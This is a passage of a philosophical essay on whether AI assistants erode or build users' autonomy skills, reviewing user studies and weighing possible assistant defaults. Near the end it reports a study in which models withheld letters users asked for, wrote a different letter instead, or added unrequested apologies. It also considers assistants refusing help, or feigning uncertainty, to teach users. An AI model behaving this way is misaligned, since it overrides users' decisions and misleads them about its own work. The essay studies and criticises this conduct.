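*AI-Mediated Self* describes a system that Choi and colleagues designed to help autistic children who speak very little talk with their parents. During a conversation, it gave the parents guidance and suggested vocabulary cards to the child. Parents reconsidered how they communicated and became more attentive to what their children expressed. Wise and colleagues studied young adults writing about their identities, who often turned to AI when they found it hard to work on this with friends and family. The researchers feared that these young adults would lose valuable conversations. Unlike the parents, who needed their children to take part, they could finish without anyone else.

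### Following a chatbot's advice

People can follow advice after using their own skills well, or to avoid using them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomized trial described here of what people do with a chatbot's advice. The 2,302 participants, chosen to represent the UK population, each had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

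Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal matter with the chatbot reported following its advice. So did 59.5 percent of the control group, because the chatbot had given them suggestions about hobbies. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore a better guide to what the personal conversation added than the 75.6 percent figure. Nobody checked whether people had done what they reported.

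People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, at rates above 60 percent. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But a language model judged the stakes, and because the researchers filtered out harmful answers, much of the advice may have been worth following. To show that people were uncritical, the researchers would have had to give some of them bad advice, which would be hard to justify on serious matters. Akbulut and colleagues mention an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification, so users don't accept everything they read.

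Giving the chatbot personal information about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. This could mean that the advice suited them better or that it was more persuasive, and the two would affect autonomy very differently.

Conversations about personal problems didn't improve well-being more than conversations about hobbies did. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterward, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true in both groups. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were also more likely to feel better. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether doing so was better than doing nothing.

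Well-being is a poor measure of autonomy on Meyers' theory, because a person might be happier after taking a chatbot's advice without having asked herself what she wanted. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether a chatbot's advice had made them feel better. A study of autonomy would also have to ask how they decided to follow it.

### Letting an assistant judge and act

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use AI assistants when no researcher has set them a task. The team analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used an automated system to rate the conversations so that they didn't have to read them. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

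Sharma and colleagues define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause one of these problems, from none to severe. For value judgments, the potential is moderate if, for example, a user regularly asks whether she is a good person, and severe if she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying that she regretted a message.

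| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low partly because about 40 percent of the conversations were about software development, where fewer than 1 percent had moderate or severe potential. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent did. Some users in these conversations asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. A few later told the assistant that they regretted it and that the message "wasn't me." Daniel, who sent Priya a reason for leaving that he hadn't thought of himself, might have said the same. There were probably more such cases, since many people who regret a message won't tell the assistant.

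Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. User ratings are therefore least useful for finding harm that users don't notice.

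The ratings of potential depend on where the automated system set the boundaries between levels. Its rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the system rated a conversation moderate and a person rated it mild, the test would count them as agreeing. The analysis also covers only one company's assistant, and other assistants may attract different users and respond differently.

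A more basic limit is that Sharma and colleagues set out to measure outcomes rather than people's capacities. Suppose an assistant wrote Daniel a message that happened to match what he would have found by examining his feelings. Sending it would fit his values, so he wouldn't be disempowered by their definition, but Meyers would say that he hadn't found out what he really wanted. And because they looked at conversations one at a time, they couldn't see whether a user was getting better or worse at deciding. One group of users asked for guidance on choices as small as whether to shower or eat first. The assistant may have weakened their ability to decide, or they may have turned to it because a crisis had already done so.

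### How to test autonomy competency itself

None of these researchers measured any of Meyers' skills both before people used an assistant for a long period and after they stopped. No experiment appears to have done this for the skills together, so nobody knows whether assistants build or erode autonomy competency.

A direct test would need a decision that is the same for everyone but has no right answer. Researchers could put each participant in one of four groups for six months. The first group would have an assistant that recommended what to do in personal matters and wrote their messages. The second would have an assistant that asked questions and gradually withdrew, the third would have an assistant that gave steady support throughout, and the fourth would use no AI for personal matters. The researchers would then remove the assistants for a month. Only after that would they tell participants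 about the decision, giving each of them $500 and three months to spend it on something they really wanted to do.

The researchers could observe each skill in how people decided:

| Skill | What researchers have mostly recorded | What this test could record |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | People's accounts of understanding themselves better | How well they predict their feelings about an activity, compared with a diary they keep while doing it |
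| Communication | Stated willingness to ask people for advice | Whom they consult, and whether any of these people were likely to disagree |
| Memory | Very little | Experiences they recall that count for and against each option |
| Imagination | Reactions to simulated lives | Feasible options they think of alone |
| Reasoning | Success at puzzles and programming | Whether their comparison of the options reflects what they say matters to them |
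| Self-nurturing | Reports of feeling calmer | How soon they recover from a setback and resume their plan |
| Volition | Stated willingness to repair a quarrel | Whether they resist a weak objection to their plan and revise it after a good one |

The diary would also help researchers measure self-correction. If a woman's entries showed that her pottery class had bored her for six weeks, researchers could see whether she noticed, worked out why and changed something. They could then distinguish people who have nothing to correct from people who ignore their discontent.

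To keep the test value-neutral, scorers shouldn't know which group a participant was in or mark her down for what she chose. A wife who spent the money on her husband's fishing trip could score as highly as one who spent it on flying lessons, if she used the skills equally well. Scorers would still need a standard for a "good" objection, and the fairest is probably that it concerns something the participant has said she cares about.

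Researchers would usually want about 400 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two groups, the size of the gap in Liu and colleagues' repeated experiment. A study with four groups would therefore need about 1,600 people to finish, and more to start, since people drop out of long studies. It would be difficult to keep the group without AI from using it, because anyone can open a chatbot on their phone. Taking the measurements could also improve the skills, since asking people to list their options and predict their feelings is a form of scaffolding. Researchers could find out how much this mattered by measuring only half of each group at the beginning.

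This test would mostly measure episodic autonomy. Ruth might have spent the $500 well before she had examined her life as a whole. To learn about programmatic autonomy, researchers would have to return several years later, ask participants what they wanted their lives to be about, and compare their answers with how they had been living.

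## Does respect require building the skills?

Suppose such a trial found that people whose assistants settled personal matters for them became worse at deciding alone. That would show a drawback of these assistants, but not that they had wronged anyone, because adults are entitled to let their skills go. Many people forget a language they learned at school, and nobody disrespects them by speaking English to them. Anyone who thinks respect requires an assistant to build autonomy skills has to explain how the two are connected.

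### The argument from respect

The argument runs as follows:

1. To respect an adult is to respond properly to her standing as someone who governs her own life.
2. She governs her life by using her autonomy skills.
3. These skills grow with use and weaken without it.
4. An assistant that uses the skills for her takes away occasions for her to use them.
5. So an assistant that respects her will favor scaffolding, which helps her learn to use the skills, over substitution, which uses them in her place.

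If respect is an attitude, a program probably can't have it. But the people who design an assistant can respect or disrespect its users, just as an architect can disrespect people in wheelchairs by designing a courthouse with steps and no ramp. So an assistant "respects" its users if it behaves the way designers who respected them would make it behave.

The first two premises use "autonomy" in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings for the word: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. Standing is a matter of rights, which people have once they meet a modest standard of capacity. Using the skills is part of actually governing oneself. Martin, the surgeon who never asked whether he wanted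 to be one, has full standing although he hardly uses his skills to direct his life. We can respect that standing by letting him run his own affairs, whether or not he ever examines them.

In her chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection, Meyers argues that Westlund needs one standard for leading a life of one's own and another for when others may intervene for a person's own good. The argument from respect also conflates the two, because it starts from the standing that protects people from interference and concludes that there is reason to improve how well they lead their lives.

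A defender can narrow the gap. The right to govern oneself is worth little to people who can't use it, so someone who takes Ruth's standing seriously has some reason to care whether she can. Respect for her right to vote, for example, forbids moving the polling station out of her reach, but it doesn't oblige anyone to teach her about the candidates. Similarly, the first two premises support a duty not to damage Ruth's ability to govern her life more clearly than a duty to improve it.

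The second premise is also too strong if it means that a person must use the skills every time she acts. Sarah Buss points out that acting on a whim can express someone's deepest cares better than acting on a decision she has scrutinized. Meyers can accept this, because she thinks unreflective acts can be a person's own when they follow from a plan she has examined. Ruth therefore has to use the skills sometimes, but she loses no self-government when an assistant books her dentist appointments.

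Mill held a version of the third premise, writing in *On Liberty* that "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used." Meyers also expects the skills to atrophy if people don't use them often enough, and thinks people should use them for significant decisions and when they sense trouble in their lives. It isn't clear how often is enough. In experiments with programming and logic puzzles, people learned less when an assistant did the thinking, but nobody has shown that adults lose the ability to find out what they want. Someone who has interpreted her own feelings for thirty years may keep the skill by using it a few times a month, just as people can still swim after a year without practice.

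The fourth premise is true of the skill that an assistant uses, but it may be false of others. If an assistant compares rents for Ruth, she loses some practice in reasoning, but she may spend the free evening asking her father what he wants. Without the assistant, she might have been too tired to do either. The premise is most plausible when an assistant takes over the skills a person uses to work out what she values.

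### Honoring choices and promoting skills

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if respecting self-government means trying to bring about more of it. Philosophers distinguish honoring a value from promoting it. Someone who honors honesty won't lie even to make ten other people more honest, but someone who only wants to promote honesty might. If respect is a way of honoring self-government, designers respect Ruth by having the assistant do what she asks, even if refusing would build her skills more.

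The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the respect people deserve because they are capable of autonomy from the respect their autonomous choices deserve. For example, we owe a victim of brainwashing basic respect and may not lie to him, but we needn't go along with his demands. Neither kind of respect requires us to improve anyone's capacities. Most philosophers who defend respect for autonomous choices take what the encyclopedia calls the authority view, that people are entitled to decide for themselves because they are capable of it, even when they choose badly. Respect then mainly limits what others may do to a person for her own good.

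An assistant that withholds help can cross that limit. The same act can be paternalistic or not, depending on the reason for it. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to write to the head nurse and turn down the job. If the assistant can't do this because it has no access to her email, nobody has treated her paternalistically. If the designers made it refuse so that she would learn to write such letters, they have substituted their judgment of her good for her own. The designers could answer that refusing a favor isn't interference, since a friend may decline to write the letter without wronging Ruth. That answer is weaker for a company that offers to write people's letters.

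It would be worse if the assistant hid the lesson, for example by telling Ruth that it wasn't sure of an answer it knew so that she would work it out herself. The philosopher Thomas Hill thinks that lies often show too little respect for the autonomy of the person deceived. Buss disagrees in some cases, arguing that a person who reasons from false information may still be doing her own reasoning, and that one might even deceive someone to help her capacity for autonomy flourish. Buss may be right that Ruth would be thinking for herself about the question, but Ruth would have had no say in whether to do the exercise, which was also her decision.

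### Kant on another person's perfection

The argument borrows its idea of respect from Kant, but he rejects the strong form of its conclusion. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He denies that another person's perfection can be my duty, because a person's perfection consists in being able to set his own ends according to his own idea of duty. Only that person can do this, so it would be contradictory to require me to do it for him.

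This objection is strong against anyone who promises to make other people autonomous, but weaker against anyone who only helps them become so. A teacher can't understand a proof for her pupil, but she can choose a good exercise. Kant himself gives parents a duty to educate their children until they can look after themselves, so he must think one person can help create the conditions for another's self-government. He could reply that parents owe this to children because children don't yet have an adult's standing, and that once they do, improving themselves is their own duty.

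Kant's duty to promote other people's happiness leaves more room for scaffolding. He says we must go by the other person's idea of happiness, though we may refuse her things we don't think will make her happy, unless she has a right to them. Coaching Ruth is one way to promote her ends if she wants to get better at speaking up for herself, but if she only wants the letter, teaching her to write it promotes an end that somebody else has chosen for her.

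In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant described how convenient it is to let a book understand things for you, a pastor act as your conscience and a doctor choose your diet, so that you needn't think as long as you can pay. He blamed this mainly on people's own laziness and cowardice, but also on guardians who keep people dependent and warn them that thinking for themselves is dangerous. An assistant that ended every answer by urging Ruth to check with it before she decided anything would act much like those guardians. So Kant gives designers a reason not to make people dependent and afraid, even though he denies that they have a duty to perfect other people.

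### Choosing to delegate

People often use their autonomy skills to decide what to delegate. Meyers thinks few would deny that a person can autonomously give up control for a while to reach a goal of her own, as a smoker does when she tries hypnosis to quit. Ruth might know that she hates comparing insurance plans, judge that a small mistake wouldn't cost much, and prefer to spend the evening with her father. An assistant that insisted on teaching her about insurance would override a decision she had made well.

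It is harder to say what respect requires when someone chooses an arrangement that will weaken the skills themselves. Some philosophers think it is contradictory to defend an act by appealing to autonomy when the act destroys autonomy, and they have used this argument against assisted dying. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that such arguments would also count against respecting any decision that leaves a person with less free choice later. We respect people's decisions to enlist in the army or enter a convent. Someone who lets a skill weaken usually gives up less than a soldier or a nun does, and can often recover the skill.

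Still, delegating one decision differs from delegating many without ever examining the habit. The smoker chose her goal, the hypnosis ends, and she can tell whether she has quit. Suppose instead that Ruth asks an assistant what to say to her brother, then whether to cancel dinner with a friend, then whether she is being unfair to her father. Each request makes sense after a night shift. Within a year, though, the assistant may be settling most questions about her relationships without her ever having decided that it should. As with her career, she may have episodic autonomy in each request but lack programmatic autonomy over how she relies on the assistant.

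To reconsider this policy, Ruth has to notice that something about it bothers her, imagine another arrangement, and stick to the change. She therefore can't reconsider it if she has handed over all her introspection, imagination and volition. An assistant could remind her every few months to think about the policy, but if it also told her what to conclude, she would be delegating that decision too.

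This reply shows that unexamined delegation is less autonomous than examined delegation, but not that designers may prevent it. Martin hasn't examined his career either, and nobody may take it away from him for that reason. An assistant may ask Ruth whether she wants to keep settling family matters this way. If she says yes, it should go on helping her.

Designers could also ask users which skills they want to keep. If Ruth wanted to get better at difficult conversations and didn't care about budgets, an assistant could coach her in the conversations and do the budgets for her. She would have asked for both, so the coaching wouldn't be paternalistic. But many people couldn't answer the question, because they use the skills without noticing. Someone might say she has no interest in keeping her "introspection skills" and then be dismayed to lose them. She could more easily say which decisions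 she wants to make herself, though she might answer differently next year.

### Unwanted lessons and who pays for them

If someone asks a pharmacist how many tablets to take and gets a quiz on dosage, she has reason to feel insulted, even if she learns something. By quizzing her, the pharmacist seems to assume they know better than she does how she should spend her time. Meyers describes unwarranted paternalism as a grave affront to a person's dignity, and lessons, like prohibitions, can be paternalistic.

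Some theorists of autonomy accept this consequence. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, quotes Marina Oshana's view that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy when her own conduct threatens it. By the same reasoning, designers could refuse to help competent adults in order to preserve their skills. Defenders of the argument from respect should reject this, because it would mean overriding Ruth's decisions in the name of her right to make them.

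The lessons would also be much harder on some people than on others. If an assistant turned three requests a day into ten-minute lessons, they would take a user about 180 hours a year. The cleaner on Ruth's ward, who has a sick mother and no control over her shifts, doesn't have 180 hours. Neither does someone exhausted by chemotherapy. Rich people have always paid for substitution. Executives have secretaries who draft their letters, and nobody proposes taking the secretaries away to protect the executives' communication skills.

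Khader's criticisms of some theories of autonomy also apply to AI assistants, though she didn't write about assistants. She describes Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of color, whose colleagues expect her to be agreeable and to spend time and money on her looks. Lydia gets better cases and promotions if she complies, and her colleagues may see her as hostile if she doesn't. Khader objects to ideals of character that would tell someone like Lydia to act as though these penalties didn't exist. Suppose Lydia asks an assistant to soften an email to a client. An assistant designed to strengthen her volitional skills might urge her to say what she really thinks. Lydia would suffer the consequences, and she knows more about them than the designers do. She may have used her skills well when she decided to ask for a softer email.

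Khader also criticizes theories that count opportunities and self-government as parts of a single good. On such theories, a new opportunity can seem to make up for something a woman cared about and lost, even if she never wanted the opportunity. Designers would make the same mistake if they took an hour the cleaner had wanted to spend with her mother and recorded a gain in the cleaner's autonomy because her reasoning had improved.

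The cleaner may, however, need the skills more than an executive does. If the company raised the assistant's price or changed how it worked, the executive could hire a person instead, but she couldn't. That is a good reason to offer her a short lesson, but not to withhold the answer until she takes it.

### An assistant with millions of users

A friend who writes all of Daniel's difficult messages affects Daniel and the people who receive them, but a company that decides how its assistant replies when someone asks whether to leave a partner affects everyone who asks.

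Most people have friends who help in different ways. One of Daniel's friends tells him what to do, another asks him questions, and a third is too busy to help, so he has to work it out himself. He gets practice without anybody planning it. If many of these conversations move to one assistant that always answers in the same way, he may lose that variety. Designers also can't leave people's capacities alone, because the assistant has to reply somehow when a user hasn't said what kind of help she wants, and any reply affects how much she does herself.

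Other people's skills matter to Ruth too, since it was a friend who noticed how much she enjoyed teaching. If her friends let an assistant handle most of their personal conversations, they may get worse at noticing such things, and Ruth would lose some of their help even if she never used an assistant herself. Their delegating would then no longer concern only themselves. Khader's example of a benefit that people can best secure together is the opportunity not to have rubella, for which compulsory vaccination works best. Compulsion would be much less useful for autonomy skills, because a lesson in introspection, unlike a vaccine, probably doesn't work on reluctant people. It is also unknown how much people's conversational skills suffer when they turn to assistants.

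A company could also do harm by teaching millions of people the same way to deliberate. Suppose its assistant prompted everyone to list pros and cons. Ruth learned most from a sinking feeling, which is hard to list as either, and she might come to ignore such feelings. Meyers defends a value-neutral theory partly because it leaves room for individuality, and people who learned to deliberate from a single program might all learn to neglect the same things. So having more users makes it more important that an assistant not weaken people's skills, but it also makes any one method of teaching those skills riskier.

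### Respect for people with weaker skills

If we owe people respect because they govern their lives, and Sharon governs hers better than Martin governs his, we seem to owe Sharon more respect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an objection to basing human dignity on autonomy, along with the worry that some people with intellectual disabilities would have no claim to respect at all. Richard Arneson similarly argues that if the abilities autonomy requires vary from person to person, it is hard to explain why everyone who has them should have equal moral status.

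The usual answer is to set a threshold and respect everyone above it equally. Marilyn Friedman, in *Autonomy, Gender, Politics* (2003), defends undemanding requirements for autonomy, partly because people who believe a woman lacks autonomy may feel free to disregard her choices. A demanding standard would therefore cause many people to lose the respect of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if someone is above the threshold but under pressures that severely limit her choices, overriding her for her own good shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes, even when overriding her is justified.

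Without a reason for the threshold, ignoring the differences above it will seem arbitrary. One possible reason is that people continue with their plans partly because the plans are theirs, and they give their own decisions this weight no matter how well they made them. Martin and Sharon are equal in this way. Another is that when we call a person autonomous, we take a stance toward her and don't just describe how well she thinks. Both ideas explain equal respect better than a theory of skills does. But they also weaken the connection between respect and skills that the argument for building skills depends on. If Ruth stays above the threshold whether or not an assistant writes her letters, respect for her standing doesn't require the assistant to make her better at writing them.

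Khader warns that if autonomy entitles a person to run her own life, rating oppressed people as less autonomous can make them seem less entitled to run theirs. It can also lead others to examine their views and decisions with more suspicion. Her main target is theories like Oshana's, on which bad social conditions lower a person's autonomy by definition. She notes that oppressed people may also rate lower on accounts like those of Meyers and Friedman, but only because they have had less encouragement to develop their abilities.

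Khader's warning therefore applies less strongly to the skills view, but it still applies. Meyers placed most women lower on her scale than most men. It would be insulting for designers to rely on this and give men answers and women exercises, even if she was right about the averages. An assistant that estimated each user's skills individually would avoid the crudest version of this mistake, but if it judged by spelling or vocabulary, it could give the exercises mostly to people with less schooling.

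Mill's record is a reason for caution about designing AI assistants to build their users' skills. He argued that society may not restrain competent adults for their own good, yet he thought despotism legitimate over peoples he called barbarians, "provided the end be their improvement." He held that they would be entitled to liberty once conviction or persuasion could guide them to improve themselves, but he let their rulers judge when they had reached that point. Designers can't govern anybody, but they too would be deciding which adults needed improving.

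Khader asks those who divide autonomy into two levels, one that protects people from interference and a more demanding one, what they gain by calling both "autonomy". A skills theorist can answer that both levels involve the same abilities. Someone who can make out a street sign can read, though she may become a much better reader. On this view, everyone who reaches the first level is due the same respect, and their skill beyond it affects only what help might be useful to them. A doctor owes two patients the same respect even if one wants a longer explanation.

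### Self-respect and welfare

Meyers also gives people reasons of their own to want autonomy, apart from what others owe them, and one is that it supports self-respect. She argues, in her 1989 book and an earlier essay, that people need to form and carry out their own plans to respect themselves properly. Martin can be proud of his surgery, but he has been carrying out his parents' plan, and he might be less proud of his life if he saw this. Meyers' macho male respects himself a great deal, but for something that doesn't deserve it. Sharon has looked at what she is doing and approves of it, so her self-respect has a better foundation than either man's.

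Autonomy isn't the only foundation for self-respect, though. People also respect themselves for being kind, brave or good at their work, and Martin is right to respect himself for the lives he has saved. The argument gives Ruth a reason to want the skills, but it doesn't give designers a right to teach them to her. If anything, it gives them a reason to be tactful, because a lesson that implies she couldn't have managed may damage the self-respect it was supposed to support.

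A simpler case for building the skills rests on welfare. On what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the benefit view, we should respect people's autonomous choices because doing so makes their lives go better. Some philosophers, following Mill, consider autonomy part of well-being, and others think it reliably leads to it. A woman who can tell what she wants is more likely to take a job that suits her and to notice early if it doesn't. She can also still make decisions when the assistant is unavailable. Someone who cared only about welfare could favor building her skills for these reasons, without any premise about her standing.

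The welfare case has some advantages over the argument from respect. It explains why introspection is worth more effort than comparing insurance plans, because a person who misjudges what she wants can spend years living a life that doesn't suit her. It also gives us a reason to weigh the cleaner's lost hour against whatever she learns.

But it depends on facts that could turn out differently. Suppose an assistant chose jobs and partners for people, and they ended up happier than people who chose for themselves. Someone who thinks well-being is only pleasure would have to prefer the assistant. Mill would have disagreed. He imagined machines in human form that built houses, fought battles and even said prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his own time for them. But readers who don't already share his view of well-being may not be persuaded.

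Welfare also gives designers no principled reason to ask Ruth first. If secret lessons worked best, concern for her welfare would favor giving them. Mark Piper's version of the benefit view partly answers this objection. He suggests that people benefit greatly from carrying out choices that express their authentic selves, so a lesson imposed on Ruth would harm her in one way even if it worked. But this harm might sometimes be small, and to explain why designers should ask her even then, we need the idea that the decision is hers. Respect is therefore the better reason for letting Ruth decline, even though welfare is the better reason for offering to build her skills.

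### What each side must concede

People who think respect requires building the skills have to accept that giving someone a finished letter usually isn't an insult, that a competent adult may knowingly let a skill go, and that it's unproven whether assistants weaken the skills they care about most. They can still make a narrower claim, that designers shouldn't weaken a person's ability to notice when her reliance on an assistant no longer suits her and to change it.

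People who think respect means only honoring choices should accept this narrower claim too. They want Ruth's decision to delegate to count because it is hers, and it stays hers only while she is able to reconsider it. Their view also gives designers little guidance about users who have made no choice. Many people type a question into an assistant without considering whether they want an answer, a second opinion or some practice, so designers have no decision to honor.

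## How advice and default settings would change

Ruth tells an assistant about the job offer, her father, her brother and the two-week deadline, then asks, "Should I take the job?" She doesn't say what kind of help she wants, and the assistant's reply will affect which autonomy skills she uses next.

### Three replies to the same question

A bare verdict might read: "No. Stay where you are and apply for the next management post in your own city." The assistant has guessed what Ruth cares about, done the reasoning for her and picked from the options. She still needs her volitional skills, because she has to tell the head nurse. The verdict may also lead her to introspect by accident. People sometimes toss a coin and learn from their disappointment which side they had hoped for, and Ruth might feel a similar pang when she reads "No," though she would then have to trust that feeling more than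 the verdict.

A verdict with reasons might read: "I'd turn it down. Rent and a carer would use up most of the raise, your father will probably need someone in the house within two years, and other posts will come up. I'm assuming you'd regret missing this time with him more than missing the post. If that's wrong, I'd take it." The assistant still does her reasoning, and some of the work of memory by selecting which facts bear on the decision. But it leaves the introspection to her, since only she can tell whether the assumption is true. The verdict's last two sentences matter most because without them she might not notice that the argument rests on a guess about her.

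A reply that draws out her own skills might read: "What did you feel when you read the offer, and what were you picturing? You ran a ward for six months, so which parts of that would you want back? You could also ask the hospital whether the post can wait. I'll work out the rent and the cost of a carer while you think." This leaves introspection and memory to Ruth and nudges her to talk to the hospital, but it doesn't give her an answer tonight. The assistant does the arithmetic and a little of the imagining, since it suggested the delay. Its questions also steer her, because asking first what she would do with the extra money would have led her thoughts elsewhere.

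A designer can combine these by having the assistant give its verdict and reasons, then ask what Ruth had been picturing. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw a recommendation first still learned from it if the explanation addressed the mistake they were likely to make. The assistant might tell Ruth, "You may be leaning toward no because your family expects it. I'd also say no, but because of the two years with your father." The experiment was about choosing exercises, where everyone can see that some answers are better than others, so it's only weak evidence about how to advise someone on a job.

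### When a verdict is the better reply

If a user says her father's face is drooping on one side and his speech is slurred, the assistant should tell her to call an ambulance now. If she asks how much notice her contract requires, it should give her the number of weeks. If she doesn't look it up herself, she loses nothing she needs to govern her life.

Exhaustion is a harder case. Suppose Ruth asks at two in the morning, after three night shifts, whether to accept the job before she goes to bed. The verdict "No, you have until Friday, so get some sleep" protects the skills she will need the next day. "Yes, accept it" would save her just as much effort, but she would wake up committed to a decision she had left to an assistant while exhausted. So tiredness is a good reason to give her a verdict on small matters, or on whether to wait, but a poor reason to settle the direction of her life for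 her if she can wait.

Ruth may also ask for a verdict, perhaps because after ten days of thinking she wants a blunt opinion from something that doesn't know her family. Answering with more questions would treat her as a pupil when she has asked for advice. Even then, the version with reasons is usually better, because it takes only a few seconds longer to read and she can skip the reasons. But if she asks for a one-word answer, the assistant should give her one.

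### Why the default matters

When Ruth hasn't said what she wants, she gets the default the designers chose. In other areas of life, people tend to stay with the default. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. About 86 percent of the new employees took part, compared with about half of those who had joined the year before and had to sign up themselves. Many also kept the savings rate and fund the company had picked, although few of the earlier employees had chosen that combination.

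In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. In one group, people had to opt in, and 42 percent agreed to donate. In another, people were donors unless they opted out, and 82 percent stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79 percent chose to donate.

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they take it as a recommendation, or because they don't notice that they have a choice. Effort should matter less with an assistant, since Ruth can override its default by typing "just tell me." But defaults still seem to matter with assistants. Most people in Maier and colleagues' experiment never asked for a complete answer from an assistant that explained by default. In Liu and colleagues' repeated fractions experiment, most people used an assistant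 that gave answers more readily, and they used it mainly to get answers. The two studies also differed in other ways, such as whether people knew a test was coming, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the default.

### Four possible defaults

Suppose Ruth makes three requests a day, needs half a minute to answer a question from the assistant, and needs five minutes to attempt a task herself. The table shows how much time each default would add in a year if designers applied it to every request, although no sensible designer would apply it that widely.

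| Default | Extra time per year | What Ruth does herself |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | None | Judges the answer |
| Ask first | About 9 hours | Says what she wants and fills in missing facts |
| Her own attempt first | About 91 hours | Most of the thinking, before she sees any help |
| One-time question, repeated every three months | About 20 minutes | Chooses which skills to keep using |

Answering first carries the least risk of paternalism, because Ruth gets what she asked for, but it also gives her the least practice. If the assistant later reduced its help, she would get less than she had come to expect, so it should start with an offer. After she had asked for several messages to her brother, it might ask whether she'd like to draft the next one herself. If she said no, it should stop offering.

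Asking first is a mild imposition, since she can reply that she only wants the answer, but she would find it tiresome by the fortieth time. If the assistant remembers her replies, it can easily learn to ask less often, drafting her work emails without asking but still checking what she wants when the subject is her father.

Requiring her own attempt first would give her the most practice and is the most paternalistic of the four. It may also help people with weak skills the least. De Jong describes studies in which making people think before they saw an AI's suggestion reduced their overreliance mainly if they already enjoyed thinking hard. In another study, people engaged with such prompts when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. The assistant could ask for less as she improved, but it would have to assess her, and de Jong points out that this takes away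 some of her control over her own development. He also expects commercial pressure against any design that slows people down, because users can switch to a rival that answers at once.

The one-time question would list ordinary activities, such as deciding family matters, writing difficult messages or comparing costs, and ask Ruth which she wants to keep doing herself. The risk of paternalism is small because she chooses, though designers still write the list. They should leave every box empty, because a preselected answer strongly affected Johnson and Goldstein's participants. The assistant would coach her on the activities she ticked and help less as she improved.

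The weakness of this default is that many people would skip the question. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) compares settings that people choose for a robot with behavior the robot works out from data about them. Chosen settings are more transparent, but they take effort, put people with little time, confidence or technical knowledge at a disadvantage, and stay the same until somebody revisits them. The cleaner on Ruth's ward, setting up the assistant on her phone between shifts, would probably tap "skip." Asking again every three months would help with outdated answers but not with skipping.

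The one-time question still looks like the best of the four, but designers need another default for people who skip it. The least demanding one is to answer plain questions and chores directly, and to answer personal questions with a verdict, its reasons and the assumption it rests on. This takes the cleaner a few seconds, and nobody has yet shown that adults lose autonomy skills fast enough to justify asking more of her.

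### Memory and changes of mind

An assistant that remembers Ruth's settings will also remember other things about her, and those may become outdated as she changes. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied what happens when a user's new instruction conflicts with an assistant's existing picture of her. He coined the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where the assistant follows that picture instead of the instruction without her permission.

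In one study, six language models each advised a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. After ten rounds of discussion, the executive reversed direction and asked for a letter that carried out the new decision. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 wrote it every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 runs and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Of the 197 letters, 71 contained changes that the executive hadn't asked for, most often an apology or a conciliatory phrase. When five of the models got the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 letters.

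The models did worse when the user changed his mind during the conversation. A founder talked through his worries about taking his company public, concluded that it should stay private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included the email he asked for. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

The executive gave no reason for his reversal, so it was fair to ask what had changed. A human adviser who had spent ten rounds on the subject would probably ask too. But the adviser would overstep by withholding the letter until he was satisfied with the answer, and writing a different letter would be worse.

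To find out how people respond, Yang gave 360 Americans an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They used an assistant with scripted replies to write a letter supporting the startup. Later in the scenario, they decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. It responded in one of six ways, four of which appear here.

| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for |
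|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 88% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 61% |
| Reopened the decision by citing their own earlier reason | 47% | 47% |
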